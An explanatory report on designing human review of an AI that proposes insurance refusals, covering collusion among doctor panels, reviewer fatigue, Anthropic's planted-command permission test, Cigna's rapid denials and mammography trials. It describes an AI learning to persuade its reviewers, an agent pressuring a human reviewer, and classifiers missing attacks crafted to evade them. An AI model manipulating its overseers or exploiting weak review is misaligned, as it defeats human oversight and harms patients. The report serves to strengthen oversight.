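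A later approach scores two doctors by how often their answers match on the same file, minus how often they match on different files. The subtraction removes the reward for agreement that has nothing to do with the case. Honest doctors' answers match 68% of the time on the same file and 50% of the time on different files, so they score 18 points. Two doctors who always write "unnecessary" match 100% of the time on both, so they score zero. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this approach to questions with more than two answers and proves that, in its model, no equilibrium gives experts a higher reward than honest reporting.

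That proof does not cover doctors who coordinate on some other feature of the file. If half the files are longer than 50 pages, two doctors could agree to write "unnecessary" on those and "necessary" on the rest. They would match on every shared file and on half of the different ones, scoring 50 points. More generally, *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that for a large class of schemes, honest answers can never score strictly higher than certain agreements to swap the meaning of the answers, such as writing "necessary" for "unnecessary".

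The insurer should therefore not base fees on agreement between doctors. Such fees would invite collusion and penalise the one doctor who notices what the others missed. The insurer can still compare answers to help decide which doctors to check. If two doctors agree much more often than their accuracy would explain, the insurer can put them on separate panels and test both on closed files.

### Influence by the AI itself

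An AI can gain influence over a panel of doctors without offering them money. If its training rewards each refusal that the doctors confirm, it benefits as much from learning to persuade them as from learning which refusals are right. It might, for example, learn that doctors object less when an explanation cites many studies. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an AI agent had pressured a person reviewing its work.

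The insurer can limit this by controlling what passes between the AI and the doctors. The AI should not choose the panel, learn who is on it or be able to contact its members. Its explanation should follow a fixed form, with each factual statement linked to a page of the file. The panel's approval should not be the only measure of success in training. These limits make it harder for doctors to ask the AI what it meant, which they sometimes need to do, but they can send questions through software that records the exchange and shows it to the whole panel.

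Asking a second copy of the same AI to criticise the explanation may not help much. If both copies lean towards refusal, they resemble Krishna and Morgan's experts with the same bias, and they may share factual errors as well. The treating physician's reply is a better counterweight.

### Rotation, disclosure, anonymity and appeal

Rotation shortens the relationships that collusion depends on. If a doctor has a 50% chance of leaving the panel before the next opportunity to return a favour, *δ* can't exceed 0.5. In the example above, that would end the deal with a threshold of 0.54, but not the one with a threshold of 0.22. Replacing five of 20 doctors a year and testing each newcomer on 100 files costs 50,000 euros, and the panel loses experienced members. Rotation does little to prevent capture if the insurer picks the replacements, as the three-year limit in Gujarat showed.

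Disclosure helps only if the form asks about the relevant ties and somebody acts on the answers. FDA committees also include patient and consumer representatives, who often work with advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that 38% of 234 meetings included a representative active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Many of these ties went undisclosed at the meetings, and about 2% of the FDA's form covers them.

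Unclear rules make disclosure less useful. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, notes that the FDA had not finalised guidance on financial conflicts more than 13 years after a law required it. The insurer's rules should specify in advance which ties exclude a doctor from voting, which the doctor only has to declare, and who decides. A specialist with a tie to one manufacturer could still answer the panel's questions without voting, so the panel would keep some of the expertise it would lose under a ban.

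Anonymity protects doctors from bribes and retaliation, because outsiders don't know whom to approach. But doctors who want to collude can still identify themselves to each other, as the conference reviewers did. Anonymity also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. In California, the refusal letter to the provider must name the responsible professional, so an insurer can hide the panel's identity only until the decision goes out. The record should always contain the names, with access limited to people who investigate complaints.

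An appeal lets someone outside the panel correct its mistakes, but only if the insurer does not choose and pay that person too. Appeals can also reveal capture. If a fifth of wrongly refused patients appeal, honest panels would produce about 21 such appeals a year, and panels with one member who always confirms refusals would produce about 65. The difference is hard to see in a single month, and a patient whose condition is worsening may not be able to wait for a second decision. Hardly anyone appeals against a wrongful approval, so appeals will not reveal a panel that a drug maker has captured. To detect one, the insurer has to send a random sample of approvals to doctors with no ties to the drug maker.

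## Keeping review from becoming automatic approval

Even without bribes or pressure, a doctor can stop judging cases. After seeing 40 correct refusals in a row, the doctor may confirm the next one without opening the file. The insurer then records, and pays 100 euros for, a review that never happened.

### Why reviewers stop checking

Approval becomes automatic partly through habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to a prompt the more often it appears. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. They found that how closely people examined an agent's requests for permission depended on trust, time pressure and the stakes. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

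As an AI improves, its reviewers can get worse at catching the errors that remain. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that vigilance declines when a system seldom fails. If the insurer's AI is wrong on 15% of its proposed refusals, a doctor reviewing them sees a wrongful one about every seven files. If an update cuts the error rate to 1%, the doctor sees one in every 100.

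Time pressure can make a reviewer's formal power to override a system useless. From 2014 to 2019, Poland used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects experts too. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

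### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a direct test of how well people review an agent's actions. Its programming tool, Claude Code, can ask users to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company made auto mode the default for most individual users and small teams. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems.

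Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

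| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. Adding a tester behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

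Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Differences between testers may explain some of the drop, because those who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

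An insurer that knows its AI's error rate can draw a firmer conclusion from a high approval rate. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 refusals, 150 of them wrong, and a doctor approves 97%. The doctor has objected to only 30, so at least 120 wrongful refusals have gone out.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The participants were general testers not selected for expert judgment, and none of their own projects were at risk if they made a mistake. Each saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether a careful minority would reliably stop such commands.

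Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm.

People did much better in a test where errors were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. In EduPanel, where roughly one AI score in five was a planted error, the experts caught 44% of the errors. These results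 fit the idea that people miss more errors when errors are rare, but the tasks were too different to prove it.

### Cigna's physicians

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna spent almost no time on a required review before denying claims. Software called PXDX compared the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses that Cigna considered to justify it. If they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, usually as part of a batch. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials.

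Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. That comes to about 100 hours, while reviewing each request for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours.

This resulted from Cigna's incentives rather than its doctors' tiredness. Former executives told the reporters that an ordinary denial cost up to a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been less expensive to pay for cheap tests. PXDX made denials cheap because doctors no longer had to open the file. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, did appeal, and seven months after his vitamin D test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary.

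Cigna disputes this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PXDX as simple code matching that involves no algorithms or AI. According to the company, the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of claims automatically and applies only after patients have been treated. These points limit the potential harm, but they don't explain how a doctor could judge medical necessity in 1.2 seconds.

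In May 2023, ProPublica reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked Cigna for documents and that two accreditation bodies had opened investigations. Several state regulators also said they wanted to look more closely. Customers sued Cigna that July.

Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its insurance plans promised. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge said that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language, and that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the customers alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

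The order decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case. It barred three of the customers from pursuing claims about PXDX, because Cigna's unrebutted evidence showed that the system had not handled their bills. By August 2026, the two sides had mostly finished producing documents, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed to spend until March 2027 arguing whether the suit can proceed as a class action, and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027.

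PXDX met the formal definition of a gate, since a doctor signed every denial before it went out. A consultation point therefore needs rules about the review itself as well as about who signs. It also needs sensible incentives, so the insurer should pay doctors for their time and not rank them by speed. The EDPS describes similar pressure in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, where targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy and many employees processed notices without proper review.

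### Automate routine approval or redesign the work

Anthropic responds to weak review by using a classifier instead of people for routine approvals. The classifier doesn't tire and users are interrupted less often, but it missed 11% of the planted commands. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, it missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that an organisation depends on.

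In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want to redesign the work so that people remain able to judge. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": the more an agent does, the less its overseers practise the task and follow its context, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in 1983.

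Mitchell and colleagues add that fatigue can feed back into training. If developers count tired reviewers' approvals as successes, the agent learns to write fluent, easily skimmed explanations that reviewers scrutinize even less.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not test any of the remedies they propose. Some of their evidence for loss of skill comes from self-reports and early studies.

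Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that needs no judgment, so that people can save their attention for decisions that do. The two sides disagree about whether removing routine approvals is enough to make people review the remaining ones well.

Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that asking people less often makes them review more carefully. In one version, a model let 8 legitimate actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 that went too far, to the participant. Participants blocked 53.9% of those 7, no better than participants who reviewed all 18 actions themselves. However, 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment may understate the benefit of asking less often.

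Standing rules written by the participants did worse. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left them to judge each action as it came up, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that those rules sent back to them. Overall, this version blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions, or 40%.

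The insurer can use both approaches. Software can check for missing pages and mismatched codes, and the AI can approve many requests on its own. But California allows only professionals to refuse requests on medical grounds, so the insurer can't replace those reviews with a classifier and has to make sure they are effective.

### How many files a doctor can judge

Too many reviews can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as an agent sends them more actions, and finds that the safest policy is to send only some of those actions. This result comes from a model, not a study of people.

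Suppose a doctor could review 60 requests a day. The AI has a 15% chance of error on 20 of them and a 1% chance on the other 40, so it makes 3.4 errors a day on average. A doctor who reviews only the 20 doubtful requests and catches 80% of their errors stops 2.4 a day. If reviewing all 60 lowers the catch rate to 40%, the doctor stops only 1.4. Reviewing everything is better only if the doctor can still catch more than about 71% of errors.

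None of the studies above establishes a safe daily number of files, but the insurer could start with a cap of 24 per doctor. At 15 minutes each, that is six hours of reading a day. A doctor working 20 days a month would complete 480 reviews. If five doctors reviewed each proposed refusal, the insurer would need 11 doctors to handle 1,000 refusals a month.

The insurer can adjust it by comparing doctors' accuracy on closed test files early and late in the day. Reliably detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% takes about 290 files at each time of day. If 20 doctors each judge five test files a week, half of them early and half late, collecting enough results takes about six weeks.

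When more files arrive than the cap allows, the insurer should call reserve doctors or use a queue-aware trigger to drop optional reviews. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, but they report no trial of either measure with people who oversee AI agents.

### What the doctor must open and write

The software could keep the decision button inactive until the doctor has opened the original test results and every page that the proposed denial relies on. This would prevent a doctor from signing 50 denials in ten seconds, but a doctor could still open the pages without reading them.

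The insurer's screen should also state the consequence of approval, such as "This patient will not receive radiotherapy", alongside the procedure code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompts showed a command without its effect on the files.

But a clearer display is not enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. So the insurer should judge a new display by how accurately doctors review closed files with it, rather than by how much they like it.

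Doctors should write a short reason before confirming a refusal or objecting to it. If only objections require typing, confirming becomes the easy way to finish a file. Each reason should cite a page, which makes it harder to paste the same sentence into every case. The studies above did not test written reasons separately. Berger and colleagues provide better evidence for having doctors record their own answer before they see the AI's.

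The software can also record how long each review takes. If a doctor finishes a 60-page file in 20 seconds, a second doctor should read it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. A doctor who knows that the minimum is five minutes can leave the file open that long without reading it. Short review times are better used to select files for checking than to rate doctors.

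### Asking about plans instead of single steps

Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as single commands, which suggests that they think harder about plans. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. In its experiment, Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in prompts to approve a single command, so the results do not show how many people would have noticed them in a plan.

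People can also check an agent's work at some points during a task, instead of approving every step or checking only the result. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), one participant said they would rather do a task alone than check an agent's every step. Salerno and colleagues report that 48 participants in the same research preferred checks partway through a task to a single check at the end. These preferences are weaker evidence than data on how many errors each approach catches.

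For the insurer, a plan might be a whole course of treatment. If a patient needs 12 physiotherapy sessions, one doctor can review the whole course for 100 euros, instead of 12 separate requests for 1,200 euros, and can see whether the sessions make sense together. Grouping helps only when the decisions are related, whereas Cigna's doctors denied unrelated claims in bulk.

An agent may depart from an approved plan, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Software should therefore compare each action with the plan and stop any that falls outside it. Irreversible steps still need separate approval, because a plan to "clean up old records" can look harmless until the agent chooses which records to delete.

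### Practice without the AI

If the AI approves the easy requests and marks the important passages in the rest, doctors get less practice at finding those passages themselves, and new doctors may never learn how. The EDPS cites as a warning the crew of Air France Flight 447, who did not respond effectively when automated systems failed in 2009, partly because they relied on those systems and did not understand them well enough.

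Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Doctors who answer before seeing the AI's recommendation already get some of this practice. The insurer could give them more by removing the AI's marks from one file in ten. If an unmarked file takes ten minutes longer, this adds about 24 minutes to the day of a doctor who reviews 24 files, so the cap would have to fall by one or two files.

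No trial described here tests whether such practice preserves the ability to oversee an AI. Showing people the system's mistakes has more support, since the EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. The insurer can train its doctors on files where the AI was wrong, including some where its explanation sounded convincing. It can then compare their accuracy on unmarked files from year to year to see whether their skill is declining.

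## Testing whether consultation improves decisions

Doctors who read every file carefully can still make the insurer's decisions worse if the AI they overrule is right more often than they are. To find out whether consultation helps, the insurer has to compare the AI alone, the doctors alone, and the AI with consultation on the same kind of cases. For each, it should count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately, and record the fees and how long patients wait.

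A study can mislead if it leaves out the results for the doctors alone, the AI alone, or the AI with consultation. Suppose the doctors alone are right on 80% of cases, the AI alone on 95%, and the AI with consultation on 90%. A study that left out the AI alone would show consultation's ten-point gain over the doctors but not its five-point loss compared with the AI.

### Counting mistakes that stay hidden

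The lack of evidence about refused treatments also makes wrongful refusals hard to count. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Random assignment avoids the problem. Suppose a lottery splits the insurer's 10,000 monthly requests in half. In one half the AI decides alone, and in the other it must consult doctors before each refusal.

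| | AI alone | AI with consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved, and the treatment proved necessary | 3,100 | 3,350 |
| Approved, and the treatment proved unnecessary | 400 | 450 |

The two halves differ only by chance, so each should contain about the same number of necessary treatments. With consultation, 250 more necessary treatments went ahead, so there were about 250 fewer wrongful refusals. There were also 50 more wrongful approvals. Consultation therefore prevented a net total of about 200 mistakes, worth 4 million euros, although nobody knows how many wrongful refusals either half contained. The calculation assumes that a treatment's result shows whether it was necessary.

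California would not allow an experiment in which an AI decides half the cases without doctors. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can still calculate upper and lower bounds on how well the AI would have done alone, because they can determine what it would have recommended in every case.

In a study of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge agreed with the algorithm 69.9% of the time without seeing its recommendation and 75.5% after seeing it, but made no fewer mistakes. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It would also have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it. On accuracy alone, this court was right to leave the decision with a person.

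### Breast screening with one radiologist or two

Breast screening has had the largest trials of systems that use an AI's score to decide how many experts review each case. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard.

In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

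*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Counting them is the best available way to measure what screening missed. The table also includes detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, and the number of readings from ScienceBlog.

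| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure met this criterion. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily produce the difference between 82 cases with it and 93 without.

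Sensitivity rose significantly, but the increase should be interpreted cautiously. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

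MASAI is good evidence for calling in a second expert only when a score is high, since doing so cut readings by 44% without a detectable loss. It did not test whether a first expert is necessary, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. Gommers told ScienceBlog that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI. The trial tested the scoring and the marks on the images together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

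### What the first reader adds

An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to the three-way comparison. Two radiologists and an AI each assessed the mammograms of the same 55,581 women, and together they flagged 269 cancers. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the AI alone flagged 246 of these, the two radiologists 250, and one radiologist plus the AI 261. Adding a radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers, or one for every 3,700 mammograms the radiologist read. Adding a second radiologist found eight more. These counts omit cancers that all three missed.

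*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. For each examination, radiologists chose whether to use AI software that tagged some mammograms as normal and warned them when they cleared one it had rated highly suspicious. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using it.

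In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or 95 recalls for each cancer. The other women in the group had about six recalls for each cancer. The AI also checked the radiologists, and its warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15.0% lower.

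However, the "normal" tag may have made radiologists check less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. The researchers also ran the AI on the control group's mammograms without showing anyone the result. Radiologists in that group found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms the AI classified as normal, a rate almost twice as high as among radiologists who could see the tag. Chance could just about explain the gap, and the radiologists' choice of when to use the software may have contributed. The gap still gives the insurer another reason to hide the AI's answer until the doctor has judged the file.

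In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), researchers in Spain led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a system that does leave out the first reader. They applied two procedures to the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk images by itself and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

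It also raised recalls by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. Images that the AI cleared could not lead to recalls, so the extra recalls came from images that radiologists read with AI support.

These studies give reasonable support for dropping mandatory reading of the lowest-risk images, provided that someone follows up interval cancers. They provide little evidence about the insurer's refusals, where the AI would turn patients away instead of clearing healthy ones.

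### When the AI is more accurate than the experts

Results across many tasks are less encouraging for human review than those from breast screening. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

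On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

One of their sources used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

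| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI. If so, human review works worst where the AI is better at the task than the reviewers.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the most recent experiments in that set, from 2022 and 2023, showed no detectable overall loss. The loss reappeared in the successor study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

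Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new study included the AI alone, so most could not test whether the person was helping. The study used AI agents to search for papers and extract data, and its human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis cannot show that this division caused the improvement.

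Medical studies show the same pattern. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. In April 2026, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* reported that a model had beaten physicians at diagnosing real emergency patients, although the model worked only from text.

A kidney medicine trial found that AI suggestions made participants more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions after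 giving their own answer and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

The doctors seldom adopted the AI's mistakes. Of 69 answers that were right at first, one became wrong after a bad suggestion. But when the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched in only 85 of 178 cases. An organisation that let these doctors veto the AI would have rejected the other 93 correct answers. The written cases were tidier than real patient records, which may have favoured the AI.

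People and AI can still do better together if neither has to judge the other's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 2,100 written cases in which groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses beat groups of only humans or only AIs. Berger and colleagues similarly explain that separate judgments have an advantage because people cannot tell well enough when AI advice is wrong. The losses above are therefore stronger evidence against giving one person the final decision over a better-performing AI than against consulting people at all.

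### How a veto can lower accuracy

Let *w* be the AI's error rate, *h* the share of its wrong proposals that a panel stops, and *f* the share of its correct proposals that the panel blocks. A veto reduces the total number of mistakes only if *w* × *h* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *f*, which means

*w* > *f* / (*h* + *f*).

If three doctors judge independently, are each right 80% of the time, and decide by majority, *h* is 89.6% and *f* is 10.4%, so the veto helps only if the AI is wrong on more than 10.4% of its proposals. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposed refusals when an update cuts the AI's error rate from 15% to 5%.

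| AI's error rate | Mistakes by the AI alone | Mistakes if a majority can block | Mistakes if all three must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 104 | 80 |
| 5% | 50 | 104 | 32 |

The doctors are as good as before, but under the majority rule they now add 54 mistakes instead of preventing 46. When the AI's error rate is 5%, the panel is wrong in 69% of the cases where it overrules the AI. Requiring all three doctors to object makes the veto useful again, because it then prevents 18 mistakes, worth 360,000 euros, for 300,000 euros in fees.

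Even at a 5% error rate, the majority rule is worth its fees if each wrongful refusal does at least 51,000 euros of harm, about two and a half times the harm of a wrongful approval.

### Reasons that do not depend on average accuracy

Rare disasters barely affect average accuracy. Suppose one action in 10,000 by an AI agent would destroy an insurer's records, at a cost of 50 million euros. Such actions add only 0.01 percentage points to the agent's error rate, but 5,000 euros to the average cost of an action. Testing may also fail to reveal them. If an agent makes no such mistake in 1,000 tests, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 0.3%.

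If reviewers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, they would still save an average of 680 euros per action, so a 100-euro review would be worth its fee here. But the insurer should also consider other safeguards, such as a backup that the agent cannot reach, which may protect the records better than any reviewer.

People may also want a human decision for its own sake. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that people may see human judgment as more legitimate and better suited to individualised justice. It adds the practical reason that a person can override a rule when the data contain errors or a case is unusual. A patient facing a refusal might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of error in exchange for a doctor's attention. But a doctor who signs the refusal after 1.2 seconds has not read the file, so the patient does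 not get that attention.

Consultation can also make a decision easier to contest, because a doctor's written reason, with a name and a page reference, gives the patient something specific to dispute. This is a weaker argument for consultation before the decision, since a human appeal afterwards can serve the same purpose when the patient can safely wait. The insurer can check whether consultation helps by counting how many patients can tell from the letter what evidence would change the decision.

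Accountability is the most disputed reason for requiring consultation. A named doctor can explain a refusal and answer for it. Critics object that the doctor only absorbs the blame for a system somebody else designed. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge". In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the family.

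*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, argues that people override algorithms in the wrong cases even when they have real discretion. For example, judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants. A rule requiring oversight may therefore reassure the public without protecting anyone.

Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, but may also be liable for ignoring a correct one. Htin would put more of the duty on companies. Those that deploy an AI would have to design a workable role for the human reviewer, and developers would have to show that the system is robust. Both would have to monitor it and report failures.

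The objection is sound when reviewers lack the time, information or authority to change the result. It supports testing what reviewers can catch before anyone holds them responsible. If a panel misses most planted errors under normal working conditions, the insurer that set those conditions is mainly at fault and should be liable.

In the example with a 5% error rate and a majority rule, consultation adds 54 mistakes and 300,000 euros in fees a month. If all mistakes are equally bad, legitimacy and accountability cost about 1.4 million euros a month. Whoever sets the rule should say openly whether they are worth that much.

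### An audit procedure

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, and using an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. For a consultation point that can refuse care, the insurer should run the test regardless:

1. Set the target catch rate, the acceptable rate of false objections and the longest acceptable wait before collecting any results.
2. Plant closed files with known answers among the real ones. Some should carry a wrong proposal from the AI and others a correct one.
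3. Send a random sample of decided cases to an outside panel that cannot see the earlier verdicts.
4. Record how often reviewers overrule the AI, by reviewer, type of case and direction.
5. Compare decisions with later outcomes, such as appeals and patients' health.
6. Repeat the test after every major update to the AI and every large change in staff.

A planted error counts as caught only if the refusal would not have been sent. This tests the whole consultation point, including the software and the combining rule, whereas giving individual doctors closed files tests only the doctors. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones and be about as rare, because people may miss more errors when errors are uncommon. A separate system must stop the planted decisions from reaching patients.

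If reviewers catch all 29 planted errors, the insurer can reject a catch rate below 90% at the 5% significance level. Reviewers with a true rate of 90% would catch all 29 just 4.7% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. The table gives the number of planted errors needed for other targets.

| Catch rate to establish | Planted errors needed if reviewers miss none | If they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
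| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

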